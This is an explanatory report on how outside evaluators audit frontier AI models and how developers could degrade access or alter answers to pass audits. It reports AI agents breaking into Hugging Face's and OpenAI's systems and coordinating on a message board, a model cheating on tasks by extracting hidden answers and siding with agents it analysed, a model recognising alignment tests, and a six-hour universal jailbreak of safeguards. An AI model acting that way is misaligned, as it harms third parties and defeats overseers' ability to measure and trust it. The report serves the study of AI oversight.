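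Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how far a developer could make up for missing tools by allowing more queries. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make, and how much access they had to the audited model's internals.

What mattered most depended on the audit. Queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than seeing the model's internals for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced the real response to a query with the response to a different input. In a third audit, which looked for lies by four openly available language models, seeing one hidden layer (an internal stage of the model's computation) was crucial, but seeing more added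 little.

Extra requests might therefore be a fair substitute for deeper access in a bias audit, but a poor one in an audit that has to catch manipulation. The exact rates probably won't carry over to the largest models, since the first two audits used small models that Goyal and colleagues trained themselves.

An evaluator can easily tell that a control is missing, because the request fails or the data isn't in the reply. It is harder to find out which controls the developer's own testers used. Developers have good reasons to leave some out. Sharing them could expose trade secrets, and a tool that works for the company's engineers may not yet exist in a form that is safe to give outsiders.

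### Documents, logs and staff

A developer can keep a promise to provide "relevant information" while sharing very little. The lowest level in Charnock and colleagues' proposed scheme includes yes-or-no statements about the developer's internal tests. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The statement is some evidence, because a false one would be risky for the company. But an evaluator who has only the statement can't examine how the internal tests worked, or judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

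In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that evaluators rarely if ever received training data or even basic documents about how a model was trained and deployed. They knew of only one interview with staff.

Investigating an incident takes more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. These kinds of access depend on one another. For example, a transcript shows what a model did once, but investigators have to run the model again in similar situations to learn how often it does so.

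The developer's servers also receive all the evaluator's test questions, and according to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. If they train on it, the evaluator's next test may partly measure memorization. A sudden jump in scores on old questions, without a similar jump on new ones, would be a reason to suspect this.

Access may be falling short if requests stay unresolved until the access period ends, or if answers repeat what the developer has already published. But there can be innocent reasons for both. A requested document may never have existed, since teams in a hurry don't always write things down. Logs can contain customers' private data, and the engineers who know the answers tend to be busiest just before a launch.

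### Scope of questions

Evaluators can answer every agreed question thoroughly and still miss the most important one. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside investigators could investigate only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Under terms like these, investigators can't follow unexpected leads or draw conclusions about the risk as a whole, though the public may mistake their narrow findings for general ones.

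Evaluations before release have a similar gap. Most concentrate on what a model can do, according to Brundage and colleagues, and evaluators typically can't see how the company uses its models internally or makes safety decisions. A report could therefore be accurate about the model but leave out a serious weakness in the company's practices.

A narrow scope is easy to spot if the evaluator publishes its list of questions. Readers can then compare the list with what the company claims about the review. The scope may have been kept narrow to get answers quickly. METR acknowledged that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

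### Publication

Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. To judge a model's risk, readers may need information that the company considers a trade secret. An evaluator may therefore be free to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under terms that required the company's approval to publish. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and it didn't change any conclusions as a result of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

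METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and none of them had the right to approve the public report. But any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its non-public information. If one had, readers would not have known whether it declined at the start or withdrew after seeing METR's private assessment.

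Anthropic is developing three tiers of access with different publication rights, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Only evaluators in the first tier need the company's approval to publish. In the other two tiers, Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may challenge in public. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires approval only for new evaluators, while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

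An evaluator who uses an ordinary customer account is bound by the provider's terms of service, which can prohibit benchmarking or restrict publication of the results. *Silent Updates* gives a company no credit for allowing independent evaluation if its terms do either.

Readers can look for a statement about redactions or notice that a report on a known evaluation never appeared. METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details. In biology and cybersecurity, publishing the details could also help someone cause harm.

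### What the developer gains and what it pays

A developer benefits from a favourable report, which it can show to customers, investors and regulators. A weak test is more likely to produce one, at least when the question is whether a model is dangerous, because an evaluator who runs out of time or tokens will usually find less. Good service also requires the developer to set aside computing capacity, assign engineers to fix problems, and sometimes prepare special versions of the model.

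The computing bill may be the smaller part of the burden on the developer. AISI paid about $10 on average, and less than $60 at most, for each attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens. A thousand such attempts would cost around $10,000, a trivial sum for a leading AI company. Engineers' time in the weeks before a launch is harder to spare, and so is capacity on the few servers that may be running an unreleased model. A developer is therefore more convincing when it says it has nobody to answer the evaluator's questions than when it says it can't afford the tokens.

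These incentives can lead to poor service even if nobody intends it. It is normal for an engineer to put a paying customer's problem first, and the company may lose nothing right away if the evaluator waits until Monday. Many such choices together can make an evaluation uninformative.

The developer also chooses which evaluators to invite back, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this gives evaluators a reason to soften their findings. The incentive is stronger when evaluators compete for contracts from the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "rubber stamping" they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

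Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that METR's access to future incidents and its free tokens depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill.

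METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with AI companies affect its reporting. In its assessment of the four companies, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve those relationships. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and an editor with no ties to the companies might have cut the same claims. Still, if an experienced evaluator with its own funding makes such allowances, a smaller one would probably hesitate to complain publicly about a rate limit.

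Developers have some incentives to give evaluators good access. They want to learn about dangerous flaws before their customers do, and a report that describes poor access is bad publicity. Both incentives are stronger if the evaluator can publish freely and the developer expects someone to discover the flaws eventually.

### Why poor service is weak evidence of gaming

Much of the poor service evaluators experience has causes unrelated to them. An overloaded provider that switches to a compressed model may serve it to paying customers too. New models are often the largest, and the largest models are slow and tend to time out. A model that is still changing will break software written for an earlier version.

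Security is also a real reason to limit access, as the attack on METR's systems shows. Reuters reports that companies also worry that evaluators who work inside one developer could take its secrets to a rival, so the restrictions under discussion include a ban on working inside two at once. Such restrictions make evaluations slower and narrower even when everyone acts in good faith.

An evaluator can infer little from rate-limit errors alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers deliberately slow down one evaluation in 20, which always causes these errors, and ordinary faults cause the same errors in half of the rest. An evaluator who sees the errors should then raise their estimate of the chance of deliberate slowing from 5% to just under 10%. The errors are a reason to ask questions, but an accusation based on them would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

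Good access doesn't guarantee a clear result. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without refusals, the raw reasoning and a setup guide. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours with the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, and more tokens wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

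## What limits have evaluators of leading models reported?

Evaluators of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have said publicly several times that they couldn't establish something they wanted to know. In four cases between April 2025 and October 2026, the limits had different causes, and the companies responded differently.

### A short test of o3

In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 before release. It had tried the model only with simple agent software and thought that more work on elicitation could have raised the scores. The results were therefore only a lower bound on o3's abilities, while a safety test usually needs to find the most a model can do.

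METR's complaint was about how much it could conclude, and it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise. Evaluators still face this problem. SecureBio, for example, had only four days with Astra.

### The safeguards of GPT-5.5

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute two versions of the model, a representative launch candidate and one that refused fewer hacking requests. OpenAI described the tests in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model.

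The institute found that GPT-5.5 solved about 90% of the expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five attempts, and completed a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish in one of ten attempts. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the narrower tasks and 100 million for the simulated networks. Scores were still rising at those limits, so these results too may understate the model's ability, though probably by less than a rushed test would.

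The institute's test of the safeguards went less well. OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.5 to the general public, so it used several layers of protection to keep ordinary users from using the model's hacking abilities. It had trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity and passed them to a second model, which blocked high-risk answers. OpenAI could also suspend or ban suspicious accounts.

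In six hours, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests. It worked on every malicious hacking query that OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer sessions where the model acted as an agent.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. To check the updates, the institute needed a version with the final safeguards working as they would for customers. According to OpenAI, "a configuration issue" in the version it provided meant the institute couldn't verify the final setup. The company didn't explain what the issue was, when anyone noticed it, or whether the institute could have tried again before the launch. It said it remained committed to working with the institute on safeguards.

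OpenAI had also run separate campaigns in which outside testers attacked the safeguards, and it reported that the final configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak those campaigns had found and verified. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one, which the institute had measured as six hours for the earlier safeguards. OpenAI's statement also covered only the jailbreaks from those campaigns, and the company didn't separately confirm that the final configuration blocked the institute's.

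In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and banning users added some protection. But he objected that OpenAI was in effect assessing its own work on a question the institute was competent to answer. Even after a successful check, OpenAI would have had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

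Of the four cases, this one comes closest to degraded access as defined earlier. The institute received a version of the model that it couldn't use to check the final safeguards. The most likely cause is an ordinary fault, because OpenAI was changing the safeguards shortly before a launch, when setup errors are easy to make. But a developer that feared a second embarrassing result would have had a motive to leave such a fault unfixed. To determine whether that happened, an investigator would need to know when OpenAI learned of the fault and whether its other testers had a working version at the time.

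Apollo Research met a different limit with GPT-5.5, the model's awareness of being tested. Apollo's tests found no sandbagging, but in one of them the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to score badly. In some of its reasoning, the model called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval". OpenAI acknowledged that this awareness complicates the interpretation of the results.

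### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case, because the investigators described their terms in detail. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and was on contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI.

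OpenAI initially offered two days on its premises, starting on the evening of 29 July 2026. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. Six of the questions closely resembled ones METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

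The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it.

The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to fix the problem.

Within this scope, OpenAI provided more than it had promised. It invited the investigators back twice, after they pointed out gaps in the data, and raised their rate limit each time.

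| Visit | Transcripts of agents' work | Rate limit, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285, selected by OpenAI | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | The same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | A further 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set | 400 million |

OpenAI had chosen the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could show how the attack worked but were a poor guide to how the other agents behaved. For the last visit, OpenAI instead searched for every agent that had used the agents' main message board.

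The investigators then checked whether the larger set was complete. They had a separate copy of the message board, so they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the matches, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators can use this method whenever they have two records of the same events, but it can't detect events missing from both, and here both came from OpenAI.

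The higher rate limits also mattered. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged 5 million, reading all 1,300 or so once would use about 6.5 billion tokens. That would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The investigators had six days and needed to go through the material many times with different questions, so they would have lost much of their time if the limit had not been raised.

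The extra visits changed the team's conclusions. In a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, Cotra said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. The team had also thought that a word used throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, that mistake might well have ended up in the report.

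The investigators still couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't measure how often the behaviour recurred. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. Giving the investigators the same access as OpenAI's researchers would therefore not have helped.

The evaluators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for data. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they stayed until 10 each night, according to The Indian Express. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, which was much more contact with staff than evaluators usually get.

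Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't have covered so much data in six days without AI help. They left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents often made errors or sided with the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and although the investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, they weren't confident that they would have caught any.

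The agreement let the investigators publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators included marked paraphrases of some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

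Readers can therefore see where the important redactions are, but not what the investigators changed in the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for being "very forthcoming" and called the exercise an excellent precedent. In a footnote, they added that concern that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their main claims. Their praise is still believable because they backed it with specific facts, such as the higher rate limits, but readers can't tell what a less cautious team would have written.

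Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, was more critical of the terms. He said in the same New York Times article, carried by The Indian Express, that the investigation had covered a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July, mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI ended the period under investigation on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, but this left later events to OpenAI's own report. The investigators didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

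OpenAI replied to such criticism in general terms. A spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR staff reviewed that claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they had relied solely on the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but didn't change any of METR's conclusions.

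The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The reviewers based part of their judgement on examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Anthropic also let METR publish the unfavourable conclusion.

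The internal report was still Anthropic's own account. Reviewers can find weak reasoning in such a document and compare it with the public version, but they are unlikely to notice anything the company left out of both or described wrongly. METR had been able to investigate further in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR (2026) received the passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. Asking questions lets reviewers follow up on vague claims, though they still depend on honest answers.

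Later reviews have had more access to confidential information. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic could make redactions, and METR could disclose that they had occurred. Some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk were not published, according to a METR statement quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers may be able to check fewer of an evaluator's conclusions when more of the evidence is confidential.

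### Did any developer game an evaluation?

None of these four cases establishes deliberate gaming. Proving it would require evidence of intent, such as a message showing that staff knew about a fault and chose to leave it. It could also be strong evidence if a developer's own testers had a working version while the outsiders had a broken one. The public record contains neither kind of evidence for any of these cases.

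In the Hugging Face investigation, much of the evidence suggests that OpenAI did not secretly degrade access. It tripled the length of the investigators' stay and raised their rate limit tenfold, which a company trying to run down their time would be unlikely to do. OpenAI benefited from the narrow scope, but it set that scope openly and the investigators published it. METR likewise disclosed that its October review relied on a single document. In both cases the developer had negotiated favourable terms, and there is no sign that it secretly fell short of them.

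The fault in the GPT-5.5 test looks more suspicious, because OpenAI had just received a bad result and the fault prevented a second test of the same safeguards. But faults are so common before a launch that motive and timing are weak evidence that this one was deliberate.

The lack of a proven case of deliberate degradation isn't very reassuring. Outsiders know about these limits because an evaluator or developer noticed and chose to disclose them. Evaluators may keep smaller complaints to themselves, and no public register lists all evaluations with the access each developer promised and delivered. Nobody can therefore calculate how often access falls short, let alone how often a developer intends it to.

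The evaluators in these cases could also easily tell that time was short, the configuration was faulty, a model was missing or they had only one document. If a developer had instead altered a few of the model's answers, the evaluators might not have noticed anything to report.

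## How few answers must a company change to pass an audit?

Researchers have mostly studied altered answers in fairness audits of models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. In this simple setting, they can calculate how many answers a dishonest company must change to pass, and the number is often tiny.

### The arithmetic of a fairness audit

Suppose an auditor sends a bank's model 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women. The model approves 120 of the 200 men (60%) and 98 of the 200 women (49%). The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, is 0.11. If the regulator tolerates a gap of up to 0.10, the bank fails by 0.01.

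The bank can pass by changing two answers. Each rejected woman it reports as approved raises the women's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes reduce the gap to 0.10.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, derive the general rule. Changing one answer moves the rate of that person's group by 1 divided by the group's size, and leaves the other group's rate alone. A change therefore has the most effect in the smaller group. To get the gap down to the tolerance, the company must change at least this many answers, rounded up:

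(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

The bank's figures are invented, but the result matches an example in the paper, where hiding a gap of 0.01 in a balanced audit of 400 queries requires changing two answers. Unbalanced audits are easier to cheat. Hiding a gap of 0.10 requires changing at least 20 answers if each group has 200 people, but the minimum falls to four if the smaller group has 40.

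A bigger audit raises the number of answers the bank must change but not their share of the total. With 4,000 applications, the bank would have to change 20, which is still half a percent.

The company has to know which requests come from the auditor. It often will, because regulators tend to announce audits or run them through a dedicated channel. Meta reportedly used Japanese regulators' search terms to find and delete scam advertisements before the regulators saw them.

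### Questions with known answers

An auditor can try to catch altered answers with canary queries, whose expected answers the auditor already knows from another source. Suppose the company changes m of n answers, and the audit contains k canaries. Let q be the probability that the company can't tell a canary from the other audit questions. Each canary then has a probability of qm/n of being among the changed answers. The probability that at least one gives the company away is:

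1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With 20 perfect canaries (q = 1), an auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a company that changes two of 400 answers, since 1 − 0.995²⁰ is about 0.10. If the company changes 40 answers, the chance rises to about 88%.

Adding canaries improves the first figure only slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching two random changes among 400 answers, the auditor would need to know roughly 311 of them beforehand, and would then have little left to learn from the company.

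The formula also assumes that a canary always exposes a changed answer. This is reasonable if the auditor knows the model's real answer, for instance from the company's public service. But if the auditor knows only the correct answer, a mismatch may be the model's own mistake. One model in Godinot and colleagues' experiments was right only 66% of the time, so about a third of such canaries would raise a false alarm.

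Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied auditors in this weaker position in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The auditor has a set of correctly labelled examples and suspects the company if its answers contain more errors than a good honest model would make. They proved that this check gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor expects, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

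Keeping the examples private helped only partly. In simulations with US census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to recognise a smile, which models do well, the amount a company could hide fell to zero as the audit grew. On the other tasks, a company could still hide some unfairness from an auditor who made 5,000 queries, because its changes looked like honest errors.

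### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues' remedy is to make the company answer many more questions than the auditor will read, without learning which ones count. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of questions.
2. The company's model answers all of them. The company stores the answers and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them. If it changes the stored answers later, the auditor can detect this.
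3. The auditor picks a random sample of the questions and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading a database entry without revealing which one. The request is an encrypted row of numbers, with a one at the position the auditor wants and zeros everywhere else. The company's server multiplies the database by this row and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read.
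4. The auditor calculates the gap in the sample, and the company passes or fails.

The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the company gives away no more about its model.

A company that wants to cheat now has to reduce the gap across the whole list. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample can be larger than the gap in the list. The paper gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability:

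(gap − tolerance + margin) × size of the smaller group in the whole list

The margin is √(2 ln(4/δ)/s), where δ is the risk of failing that the company accepts and s is the size of the smaller group in the sample. Suppose the auditor samples 400 answers from a balanced list of 2,000, and the company accepts a 5% risk. The margin is then about 0.21, and hiding an excess of 0.01 takes 220 changes instead of two. Since that is 11% of the list, 20 perfect canaries would catch the company about 90% of the time. The company can get this guarantee only if the tolerance is at least 0.21, because a gap can't shrink below zero.

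Godinot and colleagues present this as the number of changes the protocol forces a dishonest company to make, but their proof shows only that this many are sufficient. A company with less to lose might accept about a 50% chance of passing. It could then change just 10 of the 2,000 answers, which would bring the gap in the list down to the tolerance. That is the same half a percent as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would still catch it only about 10% of the time.

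Even so, the hidden sample makes cheating riskier. In the ordinary audit, the company was sure to pass the fairness test and had about a 90% chance of avoiding detection by the canaries. With the hidden sample, its chance of passing both checks is about 45%.

### What the experiments found

Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on records of credit card customers, data on criminal defendants, and Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. They trained a standard decision-tree model on each dataset and measured each model's gaps for characteristics such as gender, race and language, which gave seven cases. The auditor sampled half the list, and the company wanted to hide half of its model's gap. The researchers calculated the number of changes from their two bounds and put that number into the canary formula. Their results correspond to a q of 0.8.

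| Case | Smaller group's share of the list | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden sample | Chance of detection with 50 canaries, ordinary audit | Chance of detection with 50 canaries, hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, race | 34% | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Defendants, gender | 19% | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 40% | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
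| Credit cards, marriage | 46% | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
| Twitter posts, language | 8% | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The chance of detection roughly doubles in most cases, assuming the company erases the entire gap instead of half. The researchers made this assumption because the safety margin was larger than the tolerance in all seven cases, so no number of changes could guarantee the 80% chance of passing that the company wanted, and erasing the entire gap was the most it could do. That doubled the share of changed answers. The longer list doubled the number of changes again but did not improve detection by canaries, which depends on the share.

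A real company could probably reach its 80% chance of passing with fewer changes, because the margin comes from a cautious, general-purpose bound. The doubling is therefore closer to the auditor's best case than to a typical result.

The Twitter case shows that canaries help little when the gap and the smaller group are both small. Godinot and colleagues suggest sampling the groups more evenly, which would force the company to change more answers.

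The cryptography adds little time or data traffic. With a database of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took about one millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic. At that speed, an auditor could fetch all 18,225 answers in the Twitter case in about 20 seconds. With a database of 8 gibibytes, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times exclude the initial setup and the computation needed to run the model on the longer list, which is trivial for a small classifier but could be large for a language model.

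### Comparing the audit channel with a second source

Even if the auditor hides the sample, a company can answer the whole list with a different, better-behaved model. To detect this, the auditor needs to know how the company answers other users.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only one source can't detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, because the altered answers can look just like those of a fair model. They propose comparing answers from the audit channel with answers from a source the company hasn't doctored, such as the public website. The two sources needn't match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they disagree when the company is honest. A significantly higher rate suggests manipulation.

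The researchers simulated this with a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. It gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the men's rate, while the test required 80%. To pass, the company had to turn about 32% of the women's unfavourable answers into favourable ones. The public source didn't state anyone's gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. By cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. Detection fell to 37% when the company changed the answers for the women closest to a favourable result.

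A company can evade this method in two ways. If it supplies the data used to estimate the normal rate of disagreement, it can make that rate look high enough to hide its changes. If it recognises the auditors on its public website, it can give them the altered answers there too. The researchers suggest that auditors avoid being recognised by changing their IP addresses and imitating ordinary users.

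Before an AI model is released, evaluators have no public service to compare its answers with. They could repeat some of their questions after the launch, but a mismatch might only reflect last-minute changes to the model.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer every question honestly and change its model later. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies companies that may switch to any model of the same type that gives the same answers to the audited questions. An auditor who only repeated the old questions would not detect the change.

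How much the company can change undetected depends on how flexible its type of model is, meaning how many different patterns of answers it can learn. If the model can learn any pattern, the auditor can't infer anything about its other answers from the audited ones. Even if the auditor has checked 10% of all possible cases in each group, the company can still move the gap, which ranges from −1 to 1, anywhere within a span of 1.8. The researchers proved that for such models, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than a random sample with the right proportion of each group.

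In tests of four types of model on three small datasets, more flexible models were harder to audit. A company that deliberately chose the version of its model type that was hardest to audit usually lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Companies that cared only about accuracy mostly ended up with easily audited versions, so the danger comes mainly from companies that set out to evade audits. The tests didn't include language models, but these are far more flexible than the models tested, so keeping a few thousand answers fixed would probably constrain them very little. New random questions would still reveal a changed gap.

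The rule about keeping old answers can also be too strict. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) notes that if the auditor asks enough questions to identify the model, the company can't make ordinary improvements either. It proposes instead that the company tell the auditor which family of models it may switch to, and that the auditor work out which models in that family have the same fairness gap as the audited one.

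A company may not need to change any answers. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes companies that train many models and present the one that looks best on the audited measure. Every answer is genuine, and an auditor who reruns the company's code on its data gets the same model. To detect the selection, the auditor would also need a plan for the model search that the company had registered beforehand. A language model developer could similarly send evaluators whichever checkpoint looks best.

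### How far this applies to language models

The same arithmetic applies to any test whose result is an average. If a language model solves 50 of 200 hacking tasks and the developer wants a score of no more than 20%, the developer has to spoil 10 successes. Tests that look for a single event can be defeated with even fewer changes. When GPT-5.5 attacked a simulated corporate network for the UK's AI Security Institute, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, so spoiling that one run would have reduced the result to zero. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in every 1,000 runs, an evaluator with 3,000 runs will see it about three times, and a developer could hide it by altering those three.

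Faking a failure is also easier than faking fairness. A refusal, a timeout or a wrong step at the right moment would be enough, and evaluators see all of these in honest tests.

In other ways, cheating on a language model test is harder than in the formal studies. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) deliberately assumed the worst case for the auditor, in which the company sees every question before answering any. Evaluators of language models usually send requests one at a time. The developer may not know how they will score the answers or what result would worry them, and it would have to recognise a dangerous success while the model was still working on the task. The developer might find it simpler to supply a weaker model throughout, but that would change many more answers, and evaluators have other ways to check which model is answering.

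Canaries are less reliable with language models. A model's answers vary from run to run, so one unexpected answer is weak evidence of tampering, and the evaluator has to compare success rates over many attempts. The best canaries are tasks that the model almost always solves. But a developer that wants to hide a dangerous ability would spoil only the hardest tasks, where outsiders don't yet know what the model can do. That would leave the canaries untouched, so q in the formula would be close to zero.

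An evaluator could instead hide among ordinary users after release, but test questions are often recognisable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best. A developer could use such a model to look for tests in its traffic. But tests make up a tiny share of conversations, so the developer would probably also flag many real customers and have to give them worse answers too.

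An audit would miss some failures even if the developer changed no answers. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that misbehave only in response to a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. This mismatch can arise innocently, for example if the test questions are polite and many real users are abusive. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 test questions but in half of real conversations, an evaluator who draws 1,000 test questions at random has about a 10% chance of encountering it. In the worst case, where the trigger always causes harm and nothing else does, the evaluator's estimate of the rate of harm will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average.

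Hidden sampling can't fix this, because it protects only the questions on the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example of how much a list can miss. Language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Hidden sampling looks feasible for language model tests with fixed questions. At the institute's average of about $10 per long attempt, running 5,000 tasks, of which the evaluator reads 1,000, would cost around $50,000. The loss of secrecy may be a bigger problem, since the developer would see five times as many test questions and could train later models on them.

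The method needs a list of questions written in advance, so it doesn't fit tests in which the evaluator chooses each question after reading the last answer, as people do when they try to break a model's safeguards. Godinot and colleagues (2026) mention an alternative that needs no list, in which the company runs its model directly on encrypted questions. But this takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model, so it would probably be too slow for the largest language models.

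## How can an evaluator check which model is answering?

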